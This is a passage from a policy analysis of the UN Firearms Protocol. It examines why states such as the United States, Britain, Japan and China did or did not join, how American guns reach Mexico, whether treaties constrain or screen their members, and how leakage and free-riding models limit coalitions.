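The United States now also opposes some non-binding texts. In 2018, at a conference reviewing the Programme of Action, it voted against two paragraphs that mentioned ammunition, although Bromund himself called them "not unbearably toxic". On 29 October 2026, it cast the only vote against a yearly UN resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, which a General Assembly committee passed by 178 to 1, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), a report on a Japanese news site. The resolution had passed by consensus every year from 2022 to 2025, and the UN's meeting record contains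 no American explanation for the change. On the same day, however, the United States allowed a resolution on helping states to curb the illicit trade and collect illicit guns to pass without a vote.

### Who owns the arms makers

Outside the United States, organised gun owners matter much less, and the interests of exporters may matter more. Efrat (2010), in *Toward Internationally Regulated Goods*, tested this with a survey of officials from 118 countries. Nearly all the interviews took place in New York in June and July 2006, around a UN conference on small arms. Each government received a score from 0 to 5 based on three of the questions: whether the UN should deal with the legal trade or only the illicit one, whether commitments should be legally binding, and whether voluntary reporting was enough to check compliance. A government that wanted the strongest regulation on all three scored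 5.

Having a state-owned arms exporter lowered the probability of a score of 5 by 0.29, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.45. Private exporters had no statistically significant effect. Efrat argues that a government earns money from a state-owned exporter, can use it to reward supporters with jobs, and may want to arm its allies abroad without restrictions. Managers of state firms also have easier access to ministers. Governments find it easier to overrule a private industry. Austria's arms makers, for example, complained about regulation, but their government still scored 5.

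This result is less firm than it looks from the headline figure, which comes from a model that uses refugee numbers to measure how much harm guns do in a country. With homicide rates instead, the sample shrinks to 94 countries, and the estimated effect of state ownership falls by about a third and is significant only at the 10% level. Efrat also could not distinguish the effect of private exporters from zero, but that does not show that private gunmakers have no influence.

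Other traits mattered at least as much. In Efrat's model, the probability of a score of 5 rose from 0.11 for the most autocratic governments to 0.63 for the most democratic. Efrat argues that autocratic governments depend on guns to stay in power and fear that other states could use regulation to cut off their supply. Poor countries were more supportive than rich ones, which fits the idea that states turn to international rules when they can't control guns themselves.

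The United States scored only 1, although it is a democracy with a private arms industry. Efrat attributes this above all to the NRA. The model has no variable for gun lobbies, so this is a judgement about one country rather than a statistical result. It does fit the history of CIFTA.

Efrat was asking about the UN's small-arms process and the Programme of Action, not the Firearms Protocol. Countries with higher scores were more likely to have ratified the Protocol, but the correlation was only 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. The scores Efrat reports for individual countries also show that the link has remained loose.

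| State | Support for regulation in 2006 (0–5) | Position under the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 5 | never signed |
| Japan | 5 | signed, not ratified |
| Austria | 5 | party since 2013 |
| Finland | 5 | party since 2011 |
| Switzerland | 5 | party since 2012 |
| Sweden | 4 | party since 2011 |
| Indonesia | 3 | never signed |
| Peru | 3 | party since 2005 |
| India | 2 | party since 2011 |
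| Egypt | 1 | never signed |
| United States | 1 | never signed |
| Belarus | 0 | party since 2005 |
| China | 0 | party since 2024 |

A state's general attitude to regulating guns is a poor predictor of whether it will join the Protocol. Belarus was already a party when its official asked for the weakest possible regulation, while Colombia and Japan asked for the strongest and still have not become parties. Much of the reason is probably that the Protocol requires little. A government that dislikes arms regulation can join without giving up much, and one that wants strict rules may see little to gain from joining.

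### The signatories that never ratified

Hostility to the Protocol does not easily explain the positions of the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Australia. Browne reports that Canada, Japan and Australia helped pay for the UN study of national gun laws that preceded the negotiations. A British official told Efrat that Britain supported regulation mainly for moral reasons.

British ministers tied ratification to European law. In May 2003, a year after signing, the government said it was working with the European Commission so that the UK could ratify, and was encouraging other countries to sign, according to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament. That October a minister described changes to the EU's weapons directive as "a necessary first step" (Hansard, 2003). The EU amended the directive and in 2012 adopted a regulation on exports of civilian guns. In 2013, according to Hansard,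 the government told Parliament that these changes were already part of UK law. It broadly welcomed the Protocol's aims and supported the EU's decision to join.

By the ministers' account, this obstacle had largely gone by 2013. The UK has still not ratified, though it has had no reason to wait for EU legislation since it left the EU in 2020. Nor did EU law stop Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain from joining the Protocol between 2004 and 2007, years before the EU had finished its legislation. More plausibly, the delay removed the urgency. Once most of the Protocol's practical rules were in UK law, ratification would have changed little for British police or gunmakers, and a government with a crowded timetable could easily keep putting it off.

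Japan's record is the most surprising of the four. Japan, Colombia and South Africa have put forward the yearly UN small-arms resolution since 2001 (the United States opposed it in 2026), but only South Africa is a party to the Protocol. Part of Japan's delay is legal. As Boese noted, a state must join the crime convention before it can join the Protocol, and Japan did not join the convention until July 2017, after a long fight in parliament over a conspiracy law. But it joined the protocols on trafficking in persons and migrant smuggling at the same time and left out the one on guns, so the legal requirement does not explain why it has stayed out since then.

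Canada had not ratified CIFTA either by 2009, when only five members of the Organization of American States had yet to do so. It has joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires more judgement from exporters but doesn't require every gun to be marked. This pattern suggests that Canada's difficulty is with something the two firearms treaties share, and the duty to mark each imported gun is an obvious candidate. Because Canada imports so many guns, that duty would fall on a large number of dealers and importers.

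Legal tradition is a weaker explanation. The UK, Canada and Australia all have common law systems, and Efrat found that common law lowered the probability of a score of 5 by 0.23. Earlier research also suggested that common law countries are more cautious about making binding international commitments. But all three countries joined the Arms Trade Treaty, and other common law countries, such as India, Kenya and Jamaica, have joined the Protocol.

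### Russia and Israel

State ownership is a better explanation for Russia and Israel. Russia's arms industry is largely state-owned. Efrat lists Israel, with Egypt and Iran, among the major exporters with state-owned arms industries, and also among the countries that use arms sales as a tool of foreign policy. In 2018 Israel voted with the United States against the two paragraphs on ammunition.

The Protocol exempts sales between governments, the sales a state-owned exporter would most want to protect, so concern about exports does not easily explain why Russia and Israel stayed out. The Protocol would do little to stop either country from arming an ally. Concern about exports could still make a government wary of any binding rule on guns, even one that barely restricts it today, because later agreements might build on it. Russia's refusal to join the Arms Trade Treaty, which would restrict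 it far more, is at least consistent with this. Israel signed that treaty but did not ratify it, so its position looks less like a rejection in principle.

### Germany and France

EU law seems to have affected when European countries joined the protocol, though it didn't prevent any of them from joining earlier. The Dutch government's treaty database shows no EU member state joining between February 2007 and January 2011. Eight then joined by February 2015, as the EU completed its legislation: Greece, Finland, Portugal, Sweden, Hungary, Czechia, Austria and Denmark.

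Germany did not ratify until 2021, so unfinished European law cannot account for the last several years of its delay. The most likely cause, as suggested for the UK, is that EU rules on marking and export licences already applied, so ratification had little practical effect. That makes joining easy but gives a government little reason to hurry. Germany eventually ratified and the UK did not, which suggests that much can depend on whether a ministry makes time for ratification.

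Efrat found France more cautious than other western European countries and connected this with its large state-owned arms industry. France never signed the Protocol, and when it acceded in 2019 it attached two declarations that fitted the treaty to French practice. One concerns proof marks, the stamps that an official test house puts on a gun after checking that it is safe to fire. France declared that it would use these marks to identify and trace guns made in or imported into the country, and pointed out that the EU's weapons directive, as amended in 2017, accepts them as an alternative. That amendment, made less than two years before France joined, may have removed an obstacle by allowing French officials to keep an existing system instead of adding a new mark.

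The other declaration goes further. The Protocol's cut-off for antique guns is 1899, but France said it would apply its own definition, which includes a limited list of later models of cultural, scientific or historical interest. France therefore appears to have claimed an exception, and the Dutch database records no objection from another party. A producer can evidently join on slightly easier terms than those in the text if the other parties want it as a member.

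### China's change of course

China is the hardest case for any theory that assumes states have fixed interests. In 2006 a Chinese official wanted the UN to leave the legal trade alone, rely on political promises and add no new checks. In 2010 Efrat cited China as an exporter that would accept the non-binding Programme of Action but not the binding Protocol. But in September 2022 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the UN General Assembly that China had begun its domestic procedure for ratifying the Protocol, and China completed the process in December 2023.

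Global Times' *China is ramping up ratifying Firearms Protocol* (2022) reported that China's foreign ministry called the move to ratify a key step in carrying out the Global Security Initiative, a foreign-policy programme that President Xi Jinping had announced that April. The ministry gave the same reason a year later and added that ratification would help maintain national security and social stability. These statements are weak evidence of motive, because governments tend to describe their decisions in such terms.

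Joining may have required no change because Chinese law already met the standard. On ratifying, China declared that it had already enacted stricter provisions than the Protocol requires. But the law fell short in Hong Kong, where the treaty now also applies. In *Proposed Amendments to the Firearms and Ammunition Ordinance* (2025), Hong Kong's Security Bureau explained that the territory had no separate offence of gun trafficking, no legal rule on marking firearms, and an offence of unlicensed manufacture that covered only manufacture for trade or business. More than a year after China had become bound by the Protocol, the Hong Kong government proposed to fill all three gaps, with up to twenty years in prison for illicit manufacture. The adjustment was easy because Hong Kong had not licensed any gunmakers.

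Compliant domestic law does not explain the timing either. Efrat described China's gun control as very strict in the same 2006 survey in which China scored 0. If strict laws had been enough, China could have ratified soon after signing.

There is little sign that China joined because its interests as an exporter changed. The state still owns China's large arms makers, which in Efrat's theory should make the government resist regulation. But the Protocol threatened those makers less than China's score might suggest. It exempts sales between governments, accepts China's symbols and allows an opt-out from compulsory arbitration, which China used. China did have to accept marking for military guns, but that burden was small enough that a modest benefit elsewhere could outweigh it.

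That benefit could have been diplomatic. Four days after Wang's speech, *US can't dodge the bullet of illicit guns* (2022), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, contrasted China's decision with the American refusal to join the Protocol and called the United States the world's largest source of smuggled guns. It also wrongly claimed that the United States had not signed the Arms Trade Treaty. As with that treaty, China was joining an arms agreement that its main rival had rejected.

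However, an editorial shows how China used the decision, not why it made it. The United States had been outside the Protocol since 2001, so its absence alone cannot explain why China acted in 2022. By then the wider relationship had changed, with China competing with the United States for influence over international security. China had also just launched a programme for which it needed concrete achievements. The best explanation of the timing is that membership required little of China and offered a growing diplomatic reward, although the evidence for this is circumstantial.

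### Which causes can fade

Legal obstacles are the easiest to remove. The EU finished its legislation, Japan joined the crime convention and France found a way to keep its proof marks. But the British and Japanese cases show that removing an obstacle does not give a government a reason to act, and a state that can join easily may wait decades to do so. A deadline or a benefit reserved for parties might have helped, but the Protocol offered these governments neither.

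State ownership of arms makers changes slowly, but China's decision to join shows that it need not keep a country out of a treaty that does not cover government sales. The diplomatic incentive to join is less predictable because it depends on rivalry. Part of its value to China came from the American absence, so it would shrink if the United States joined. The incentive is also strongest when membership imposes few burdens, and China's decision is not evidence that it would have accepted heavy ones for the same advantage.

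The American obstacle is the most durable. It combines the Senate's two-thirds rule for approving treaties with a well-organised group of voters who see an international gun treaty as a threat to their rights. The rule alone does not keep the United States out, since the Senate approved the rest of the crime package under it. Changing the rule would take a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Negotiators have tried to reassure the voters who object by putting a disclaimer in CIFTA's preamble and keeping rules on possession out of the Protocol, but neither treaty has come to a vote in the Senate.

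## What the Protocol does about a producer outside it

As long as the United States stays out, the Protocol can affect American guns only through the countries that joined. It doesn't forbid them to trade with non-parties. Some of its duties apply to a party's factories and exports regardless of the buyer, but other provisions apply only between parties. For example, Article 3 limits the definition of illicit trafficking to guns that move from or across one party's territory to the territory of another.

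### One pistol, two borders

Suppose a factory in Italy makes a pistol, a dealer in Texas sells it, and a smuggler carries it into Mexico. Italy and Mexico are parties to the Protocol, but the United States is not.

In Italy the Protocol applies in full, wherever the pistol is going. The factory must have a licence, the pistol must have a unique mark, and Italy must ensure that the information needed to trace the pistol is kept for at least ten years.

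Most of the export duties apply at the first border too. Before Italy licenses the shipment, Article 10 requires it to check that "the importing States" have authorised the import. The same article uses "State Party" when it means a party, so "importing States" includes the United States, and Italy must ask for an American import permit just as it would ask for a Mexican one. But Italy has no right to confirmation that the pistol arrived, because only an importing party has to give it. If the factory shipped the pistol to Texas without a licence, that would not be illicit trafficking under the Protocol, because the United States is not a party. Italy must run an effective licensing system, but Article 5 does not require it to treat this shipment as a crime.

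The EU closed that gap for its own members with *Regulation (EU) No 258/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), which implements Article 10 of the Protocol and defines trafficking to include unauthorised movement to any country outside the Union. Any party to the Protocol could make the same simple change.

Once the pistol is in the United States, the Protocol imposes no duties on anyone who handles it. American law alone determines whether the importer must stamp it and the dealer must record the sale.

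The Protocol does least at the second border. The United States has no duty under it to license the export or to punish the smuggler. Mexico must have an import licensing system and take appropriate border measures. But because the pistol arrives from a non-party, its arrival is not illicit trafficking as the treaty defines it, and Article 5 does not oblige Mexico to criminalise it, though Mexico does. A lawyer might argue that the pistol moved from Italy to Mexico, which are both parties, and that Texas was only a stop on the way. That argument could work for a crate in transit to a Mexican buyer, but it is much harder to make once an American importer has lawfully brought the pistol in and a dealer has sold it.

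When Mexican police recover the pistol, they can ask Italy to trace it, and Article 12 requires Italy to answer promptly. Italian records will identify the American importer. But the next record, which would name the buyer, is in the United States, and the Protocol does not require the United States to look it up.

The crime convention covers part of this gap, because both the United States and Mexico are parties to it. If an organised group smuggled the pistol and the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, the convention requires the United States to help Mexico gather evidence. This help is useful in a prosecution but is a slow way to trace thousands of guns a year.

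Pistols with this kind of history are common. ATF's *Data Source* (2021) is a set of tables from the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives on guns that police recovered in Mexico and submitted to the agency for tracing. American importers had lawfully brought 3,711 of the guns recovered in 2020 into the United States. From 2015 to 2020 the total was 19,782, or 27% of the guns that ATF linked to the United States. The tables don't list countries of manufacture, so they don't show how many of these guns were made in states that are parties to the Protocol.

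### What American law already requires

The gap matters less than the treaty text suggests, because US federal law already covers most of the same ground.

| Protocol duty | US federal law | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| License makers and mark each gun | Commercial makers need a licence and must put a serial number on every gun | People may make guns for their own use with neither |
| Mark imported guns | The importer's name must be on the gun | No year of import, which the Protocol requires only "where possible" |
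| Keep tracing records for ten years | Licensed makers, importers and dealers keep records, and hand them to ATF if they close | No federal record of most private resales |
| License exports after checking with the importing and transit states | Exporters need a licence | No general rule that every importing state must have authorised the purchase and every transit state agreed in writing |
| Make trafficking a crime | Smuggling guns abroad is a crime, and a 2022 law added specific offences of gun trafficking and buying for someone else | Little or none |
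| Answer tracing requests | ATF traces guns for foreign police | No duty under the Protocol to do so |

American law on import marks is arguably as strict as the Protocol. ATF says a foreign gun must carry the name of its US importer, and that it traces the gun through that importer rather than the foreign factory. For the Italian pistol, this mark would let Mexican police start with the American part of the supply chain instead of going through Italy.

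US record-keeping is also less of a problem than one might expect. US rules have long required dealers to keep their sales records for at least twenty years, twice the Protocol's minimum, and a dealer who closes has thirty days to deliver them to the authorities. But federal law requires no paperwork when one private owner sells to another in the same state, so a trace usually stops at the first retail buyer. The Protocol might not change this, because it defines tracing as following a gun "from manufacturer to purchaser", which a government could plausibly read as ending with the first sale.

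The clearest conflict is over home-made guns. The Protocol treats any manufacture without a licence or without a mark as illicit, whereas US federal law lets people who may lawfully own a gun build one for themselves. In 2022 ATF adopted a rule that required serial numbers on some kits of parts, and the Supreme Court upheld it in March 2025, but federal law still allows people to make guns at home. Some states have stricter laws. For the United States to join without a reservation, Congress would probably have to change federal law on home-made guns, one of the issues gun-rights groups care about most.

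American export controls match the Protocol only in part. Every commercial exporter needs a licence from the Commerce or State Department, and for sales to members of the Organization of American States must also obtain the buyer's import permit. The import permit rule follows CIFTA, which the United States has not ratified either. For sales to other countries, American checks on the importing government have been looser than Article 10 requires.

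If the United States joined the Protocol, therefore, little would change for its gunmakers and dealers apart from the rules on home manufacture and some extra export paperwork. The larger change would be legal, because at present Congress or a federal agency can weaken any of these rules, and ATF can stop answering Mexican requests, without breaching the Protocol.

### A European rule in British law

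Britain still applies a regulation written to implement a treaty that it never ratified. The EU announced in 2005 that it would put Article 10 into European law so that it could join the Protocol, and it did so through Regulation 258/2012. When the United Kingdom left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020, it kept the regulation and replaced the references to member states with references to itself. According to a British notice published by the World Trade Organization (WTO, 2022), the retained version has applied since 31 December 2020. The notice lists the crime convention under international commitments, with "UN Firearms Protocol" in brackets, although the United Kingdom is not a party to the Protocol.

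The British text follows Article 10 closely, including its checks with importing and transit countries. Like Switzerland in its reservation, Britain may treat a transit country's silence as consent, in Britain's case after twenty working days. The requirement to consult transit countries does not apply to shipments that pass through a port or airport without changing ship or plane. The regulation excludes automatic weapons and guns designed for military use, which other British export rules cover. It keeps the EU's wider definition of trafficking, so it also covers unauthorised shipments to non-parties.

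The regulation is still in force, but the EU is replacing its own version. The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2025) says that equivalent rules apply across the United Kingdom. Part of the new EU regulation took effect in February 2025, and most of it will apply from 12 February 2029, when the EU repeals the old one. It adds import authorisations, controls on semi-finished guns and parts, a central database and electronic licensing. The new regulation will apply in Northern Ireland because Northern Ireland still follows some EU law on goods. Great Britain will keep the older rules unless ministers decide otherwise. According to the memorandum, the government expected to consult later in 2025 on similar measures for the whole country.

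Canada has also put parts of the Protocol into its own law without joining, as a Canadian official described at a 2024 meeting of the treaty's firearms working group, according to the United Nations' *Report on the meeting of the Working Group on Firearms* (2024). Canada and Japan even help pay for other countries to comply. UNODC's *Activities of the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime* (2024), which covers its work on the Protocol from mid-2022 to mid-2024, lists both as donors.

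These governments accept many of the Protocol's rules but decline to be bound by them. Ratification would matter if a later government wanted to relax those rules, because it would have to either withdraw from the Protocol first or violate it.

### Guns recovered in Mexico

Many American guns still reach Mexican criminals, even though American law may look adequate on paper. Mexican authorities send ATF the details of guns they recover, and ATF contacts the maker or importer, then each wholesaler and dealer in turn, until it finds the first retail buyer or the records run out. ATF does this for many other countries too, but guns recovered in Mexico made up 74% of the foreign crime guns it traced to a purchaser between 2017 and 2021, according to its report *Firearm Commerce, Crime Guns, and the Southwest Border*.

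In 2020 ATF received 19,762 guns from Mexico for tracing and found that 13,375 of them, or 68%, had been made in the United States or lawfully imported there. The share stayed between 68% and 71% from 2015 to 2020 and does not seem to have changed much since. *Registros de EU revelan que 7 de cada 10 armas aseguradas*, a September 2026 report in the Mexican newspaper Zócalo, put it at seven in ten, also based on US government records.

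The 68% is a share of traced guns only, and ATF warns that these are not a random sample and do not represent crime guns in general. Mexican police do not submit every gun they seize, and they have more reason to submit one that looks American, which would push the share up. Other errors push it down. In 2020 ATF could not determine a source country for 6,387 guns. Some had a foreign maker and no importer's name on the request, either because they had never entered the United States or because an official did not copy the name down. For others, even the maker was unclear. If some of those guns had passed through American shops, the true American share of the traced guns was above 68%.

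Mexican government files that hackers leaked in 2022 give a similar picture. The Conversation's *Mexican drug cartels use hundreds of thousands of guns* reports that the files describe close to 24,000 guns recovered between December 2018 and November 2020, and that ATF had traced more than 15,000 of them, or just over 60%, to the United States. Because these traces also come from ATF, the files are not an independent check on the published tables, but they suggest that the tables do not differ greatly from what Mexican officials see.

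ATF cannot always trace a gun to its first retail buyer. It did so for 52% of the guns from 2020 that it linked to the United States, compared with about 75% of guns recovered inside the country. Traces usually fail because the request is incomplete, the serial number has been filed off, dealer records are missing or the gun is old. Better training for the Mexican officers who fill in the requests might therefore improve tracing as much as a new legal duty on the United States would.

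The sales that ATF can trace to a buyer are concentrated near the border. El Imparcial's *Cuatro estados de EEUU concentran el 77% de las armas rastreadas* (2026), citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, reported that four states accounted for 77% of 44,722 guns recovered in Mexico between 2020 and 2024. Texas came first, followed by Arizona and California. That is about 8,900 guns a year, too few to be all the guns of American origin, so the total probably counts only those that ATF traced to a buyer. If so, the 77% is a share of successful traces and doesn't measure how many Mexican crime guns are American.

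Cooperation between US agencies has been surprisingly slow. GAO recommended that ATF share its data on guns recovered in Mexico with Homeland Security Investigations, the customs investigators who pursue smugglers. ATF began sending annual totals, but in July 2025 the two agencies were still working out how to share information on individual cases. IBTimes UK's *ATF Intercepts 4,359 Firearms with an Average of 1,600 Daily Rounds* (2025) gives ATF's count of guns bound for Mexican gangs that were stopped before they crossed the border. The 4,359 guns equal about a third of the number of American-sourced guns that Mexico recovered and submitted in 2020 alone, and that number includes only guns that Mexican police found.

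In 2021 Mexico also sued seven gunmakers and a distributor in a US court in Massachusetts, arguing that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers. A 2005 US law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, shields gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products. It makes an exception for a company that knowingly broke a law on gun sales and thereby caused the harm. Mexico said the companies fell within the exception because they had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

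On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, accepted that some dealers sell to traffickers and that makers know it, but found that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies had helped with. The companies had not joined in the dealers' crimes by selling to all licensed dealers through ordinary channels and failing to cut off the bad ones. The ruling does not bar suits against dealers who knowingly make illegal sales, and Mexico had filed one against five Arizona gun shops in 2022.

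The result would probably have been the same if the United States had joined the Protocol. Article 5 requires parties to criminalise intentional aiding and abetting, which US law already does. The Protocol does not give victims a right to sue manufacturers or require a manufacturer to stop supplying a dealer whose guns keep turning up at crime scenes. Mexico complained most about lawful sales to careless or corrupt shops, which the treaty largely does not regulate.

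### Whether the parties behave differently

Even if membership would change little for the United States, there is good evidence that the Protocol has changed laws elsewhere. The EU's 2012 regulation is one example. North Macedonia amended its criminal code in 2023 with UNODC's help, and an official told the working group that its offences now fully matched the Protocol. For mid-2022 to mid-2024, UNODC counted legislative reviews for eleven countries, two draft gun laws, and two countries that had brought their criminal codes into line. Most of this help goes to states with weak controls, few of which export many guns.

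There is much less evidence about conduct. UNODC's last global study of gun trafficking dates from 2020. The UN Information Service's press release on it described trafficking as largely invisible until someone uses the gun in another crime. About two-thirds of seizures were made for illegal possession, which doesn't show how the owner got the gun. HSToday (2020), a US news site on homeland security, reported the study's finding that almost all trafficking between regions could be traced back to North America, Europe and Western Asia. Europe has many parties to the Protocol, including large producers such as Italy and Spain, so membership does not stop a region from being a source. This doesn't mean the treaty failed there, because guns can leak from old military stocks long after a factory has marked and recorded them properly.

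Even a fall in seizures would be hard to interpret. *Measuring the scope and scale of illicit arms trafficking* (2025), a paper from the Global Initiative (GI-TOC), notes that a change in the UN's main indicator could reflect a change in the market, in police work or in both. This indicator is the share of recovered guns whose illicit origin the authorities have established. In data from 14 countries, it was only 28%. Countries that traced a high share of their guns tended to have seized few, and some that seized many traced few of them. A country could therefore improve its score by seizing fewer guns.

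Better data on where guns come from may be coming, but they will not show what would have happened without the treaty. The EU has given UNODC €1,165,000 for a new global study, according to the *EU Statement at the Working Group on Firearms* (2026), a speech published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The study will use a questionnaire for 2026–27 with more detail on seizures and traces, according to the UNODC-INEGI Center of Excellence (2026), which UNODC runs with Mexico's statistics institute.

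The treaty's review mechanism, under which governments examine each other's laws and practice, should have filled some of this gap. When the working group met in April 2024, more than five years after the parties had set the mechanism up, only 73 of 189 country reviews under the crime convention and its protocols were active. For the Firearms Protocol, 60% of reviews showed no activity. Delegates had no list of findings to discuss, so they listened to a presentation on delays instead. Governments had been slow to name the officials responsible, some of those officials did not reply, and nearly all the work took place online. UNODC also told the parties that its firearms section had no dedicated posts in the regular UN budget and depended on donations tied to particular projects. An update on the mechanism was still on the agenda in May 2026.

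No study appears to isolate the Protocol's effect on trafficking, tracing or how gunmakers behave. The belief that it works is based on changes in law and the reasonable assumption that marked guns with good records are easier to trace, though the view that it has no effect is no better supported.

### Joining a treaty one already obeys

Governments often join treaties they already obey, so comparing parties with non-parties would not show whether the Protocol changes what governments do, even with good data. If parties mark more of their guns than non-parties do, the Protocol may have caused the difference, or the governments that joined may have marked their guns anyway.

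Political scientists have debated this problem in relation to a different agreement, Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that these countries were less likely to impose such restrictions, and concluded that the commitment constrained them. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the commitment might not be the cause, because governments that accept may differ from the rest in ways no dataset records, such as how determined they are to keep their markets open. Von Stein built a statistical model that estimated the decision to accept and the later behaviour together, so that a hidden trait could influence both. The estimated effect of the commitment itself was then small.

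Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accepted that selection was a real problem but argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence that it screens does not disprove that it constrains. They also objected that von Stein's results depended heavily on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors were distributed. They instead matched countries that had accepted Article VIII with similar countries that had not, and found that the commitment still had a sizeable effect, close to Simmons's original estimate. But matching can only balance traits that researchers have measured, and von Stein was worried about the unmeasured ones. The size of the effect therefore remains uncertain, even in a case with far better data than exist for guns.

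Screening looks like the better first guess for the large gun exporters. China is the clearest case. It declared on joining that its laws were already stricter than the Protocol. In April 2024, Chinese officials told the working group that tough sentencing had brought a significant fall in gun and explosives crime. The Protocol had bound China for less than three months by then, so membership did not cause the fall, but a researcher who simply compared crime in parties and non-parties would count it in the treaty's favour.

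Other comparisons would understate the treaty's effect. Careful governments change their laws before they ratify, so a study that compared a country just before and just after joining would miss much of what the treaty had achieved. The EU's export rules, for example, were in place before it joined in 2014. Non-parties can also adopt a treaty's rules. Britain, a non-party, and Italy, a party, spent years under the same European regulation, which was written to implement the Protocol. A comparison of their export licensing would find little difference and miss the Protocol's influence on both.

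## How much one outsider can undo

An outsider that follows a treaty's rules anyway, as Britain largely does with the Protocol's export rules, does the parties little harm. Outsiders can do more harm when the parties agree to make less of something, because the cut raises the price and gives producers outside the treaty a reason to make more. Leakage is the share of the parties' cut that this extra production offsets.

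### The leakage formula

Economists have studied leakage closely in the oil market. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derived it from how strongly supply and demand respond to price. Their reasoning gives a simple formula for a treaty whose parties have capped their output:

leakage = qe / (qe + d)

Here q is the non-parties' share of world supply before the cut. When the price rises by 1%, non-parties raise their output by e% (their supply elasticity) and buyers reduce their purchases by d% (the demand elasticity). The parties' supply elasticity does not appear in the formula because the cap stops them from responding to the price.

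Suppose the world makes 1,000 guns a year, 780 in the parties' factories and 220 outside, with e = 1 and d = 0.5. The parties cut their output by 72. Buyers now want more guns than the factories supply, so the price rises by about 10%, until supply and demand match again. At that price the outsiders make 22 more guns (10%) and buyers take 50 fewer (5%), which together account for the missing 72. The outsiders have replaced 22 of the 72 guns, so leakage is 31%. In general, each 1% rise in price closes part of the gap through extra supply, in proportion to qe, and the rest through lower demand, in proportion to d. Leakage is the share closed by extra supply, or qe/(qe + d).

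The 22% in this example is the United States' share of reported small-arms exports, but the elasticities are only illustrative. If nearly all the large producers had stayed out, with q assumed to be 0.9, the same elasticities would give leakage of 64%. Leakage alone understates the difference, because the parties would also have much less output to cut. When parties with 78% of supply cut their output by a tenth, world supply falls by about 5.4%, compared with less than 0.4% when the parties have only 10% of supply.

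Leakage reaches 100% only if buyers will take the same quantity at any price, or if outsiders can expand without limit at the current price. Prest and colleagues consider full replacement implausible, though people who favour more drilling in the United States have sometimes argued that other producers would replace every barrel left in the ground. In their central estimates, abandoning a barrel cuts net emissions by 40–50% of what that barrel would have caused, and nearly 99% of their 1.53 million simulations showed at least some cut. These results come from models, since nobody can observe which well pumped more because another one closed.

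An arms maker that can't expand this year can build another factory in a few years, so elasticities are usually larger in the long run. An AI developer may be able to expand much faster if it can serve new customers by renting more servers. If e were 10 instead of 1, an outsider with 22% of supply would undo 81% of the parties' cut.

The effect of a cap also depends on how harmful the outsiders' product is. Prest and colleagues subtract the emissions of the replacement oil from those of the oil left in the ground. A barrel from Canada's oil sands causes about 650 kg of emissions. Leaving it in the ground saves about 350 kg if the replacement comes from the world's oil fields in proportion to their output, but only 280 kg if it comes from other oil sands. By the same arithmetic, a cap could backfire if the outsiders' guns were harder to trace or their AI systems less carefully tested. With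 leakage of 31%, their product would have to do more than three times as much harm per unit as the parties' product before the cap made things worse. With leakage of 64%, it would have to do only about 1.6 times as much.

The formula applies only loosely to the Firearms Protocol, which requires no cut that outsiders could undo. Marking and licensing raise gunmakers' costs somewhat, which could send a few buyers to non-parties, but probably not many. The formula is more useful for the illicit trade, where q is the outsiders' share of the guns that traffickers can get. If the parties make it harder for traffickers to buy guns, traffickers can turn to countries outside the treaty. ATF's traces suggest that the American share could be far above 22% for Mexican gangs.

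### Why coalitions stay small

A state outside a treaty can also benefit from the members' restraint while exercising none itself, even if it produces no more than before. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (2000) distinguishes this problem, free riding, from leakage.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a simple model to work out how many states would join a treaty under these conditions. The states are identical, and each decides whether to restrain itself. A state that does so gives up c and provides a benefit of b to every state, including itself. Because c is larger than b, no state gains by restraining itself alone, but all would be better off if every state did so.

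A treaty's members decide together what to do. If k of them restrain themselves, each gains kb and loses c, so restraint is worthwhile for the group only if kb is at least c. Barrett found that the stable coalition is the smallest one that meets this condition. With c = 10 and b = 3, three members would each gain 9 and lose 10, so they wouldn't restrain themselves. Four would each gain 12 and lose 10, so the stable coalition has four members. The table shows the payoffs in a world of ten such states.

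| States that restrain themselves | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | no outsiders |

None of the four would leave, because the other three would then stop restraining themselves and the leaver's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. A fifth state does better outside. The other four will carry on without it, so it receives 12 as an outsider and only 5 as a member. By joining, it would give up 10 and gain only 3 in extra benefit. If five states did join, any of them could gain by leaving, and membership would fall back to four.

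The four members produce a total gain of 80 for the ten states, while restraint by all ten would produce 200. More states join when there is less to gain. If b were only 1.1, restraint would be worthwhile only if all ten states took part, and all ten would join, but each would gain just 1. Barrett concluded that a treaty can sustain full cooperation among the world's states only when the total gains are small. The Protocol, with its many parties and modest duties, is consistent with this pattern.

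Barrett argues that repeated dealings wouldn't solve the problem, because the states wouldn't carry out their threats. The ten states could agree that if one ever broke ranks, the others would abandon restraint for good. But after one left, the other nine would each receive 17 by continuing their restraint and nothing by abandoning it, so they would have every reason to renegotiate. The outsider can foresee this, so the threat wouldn't deter it from leaving.

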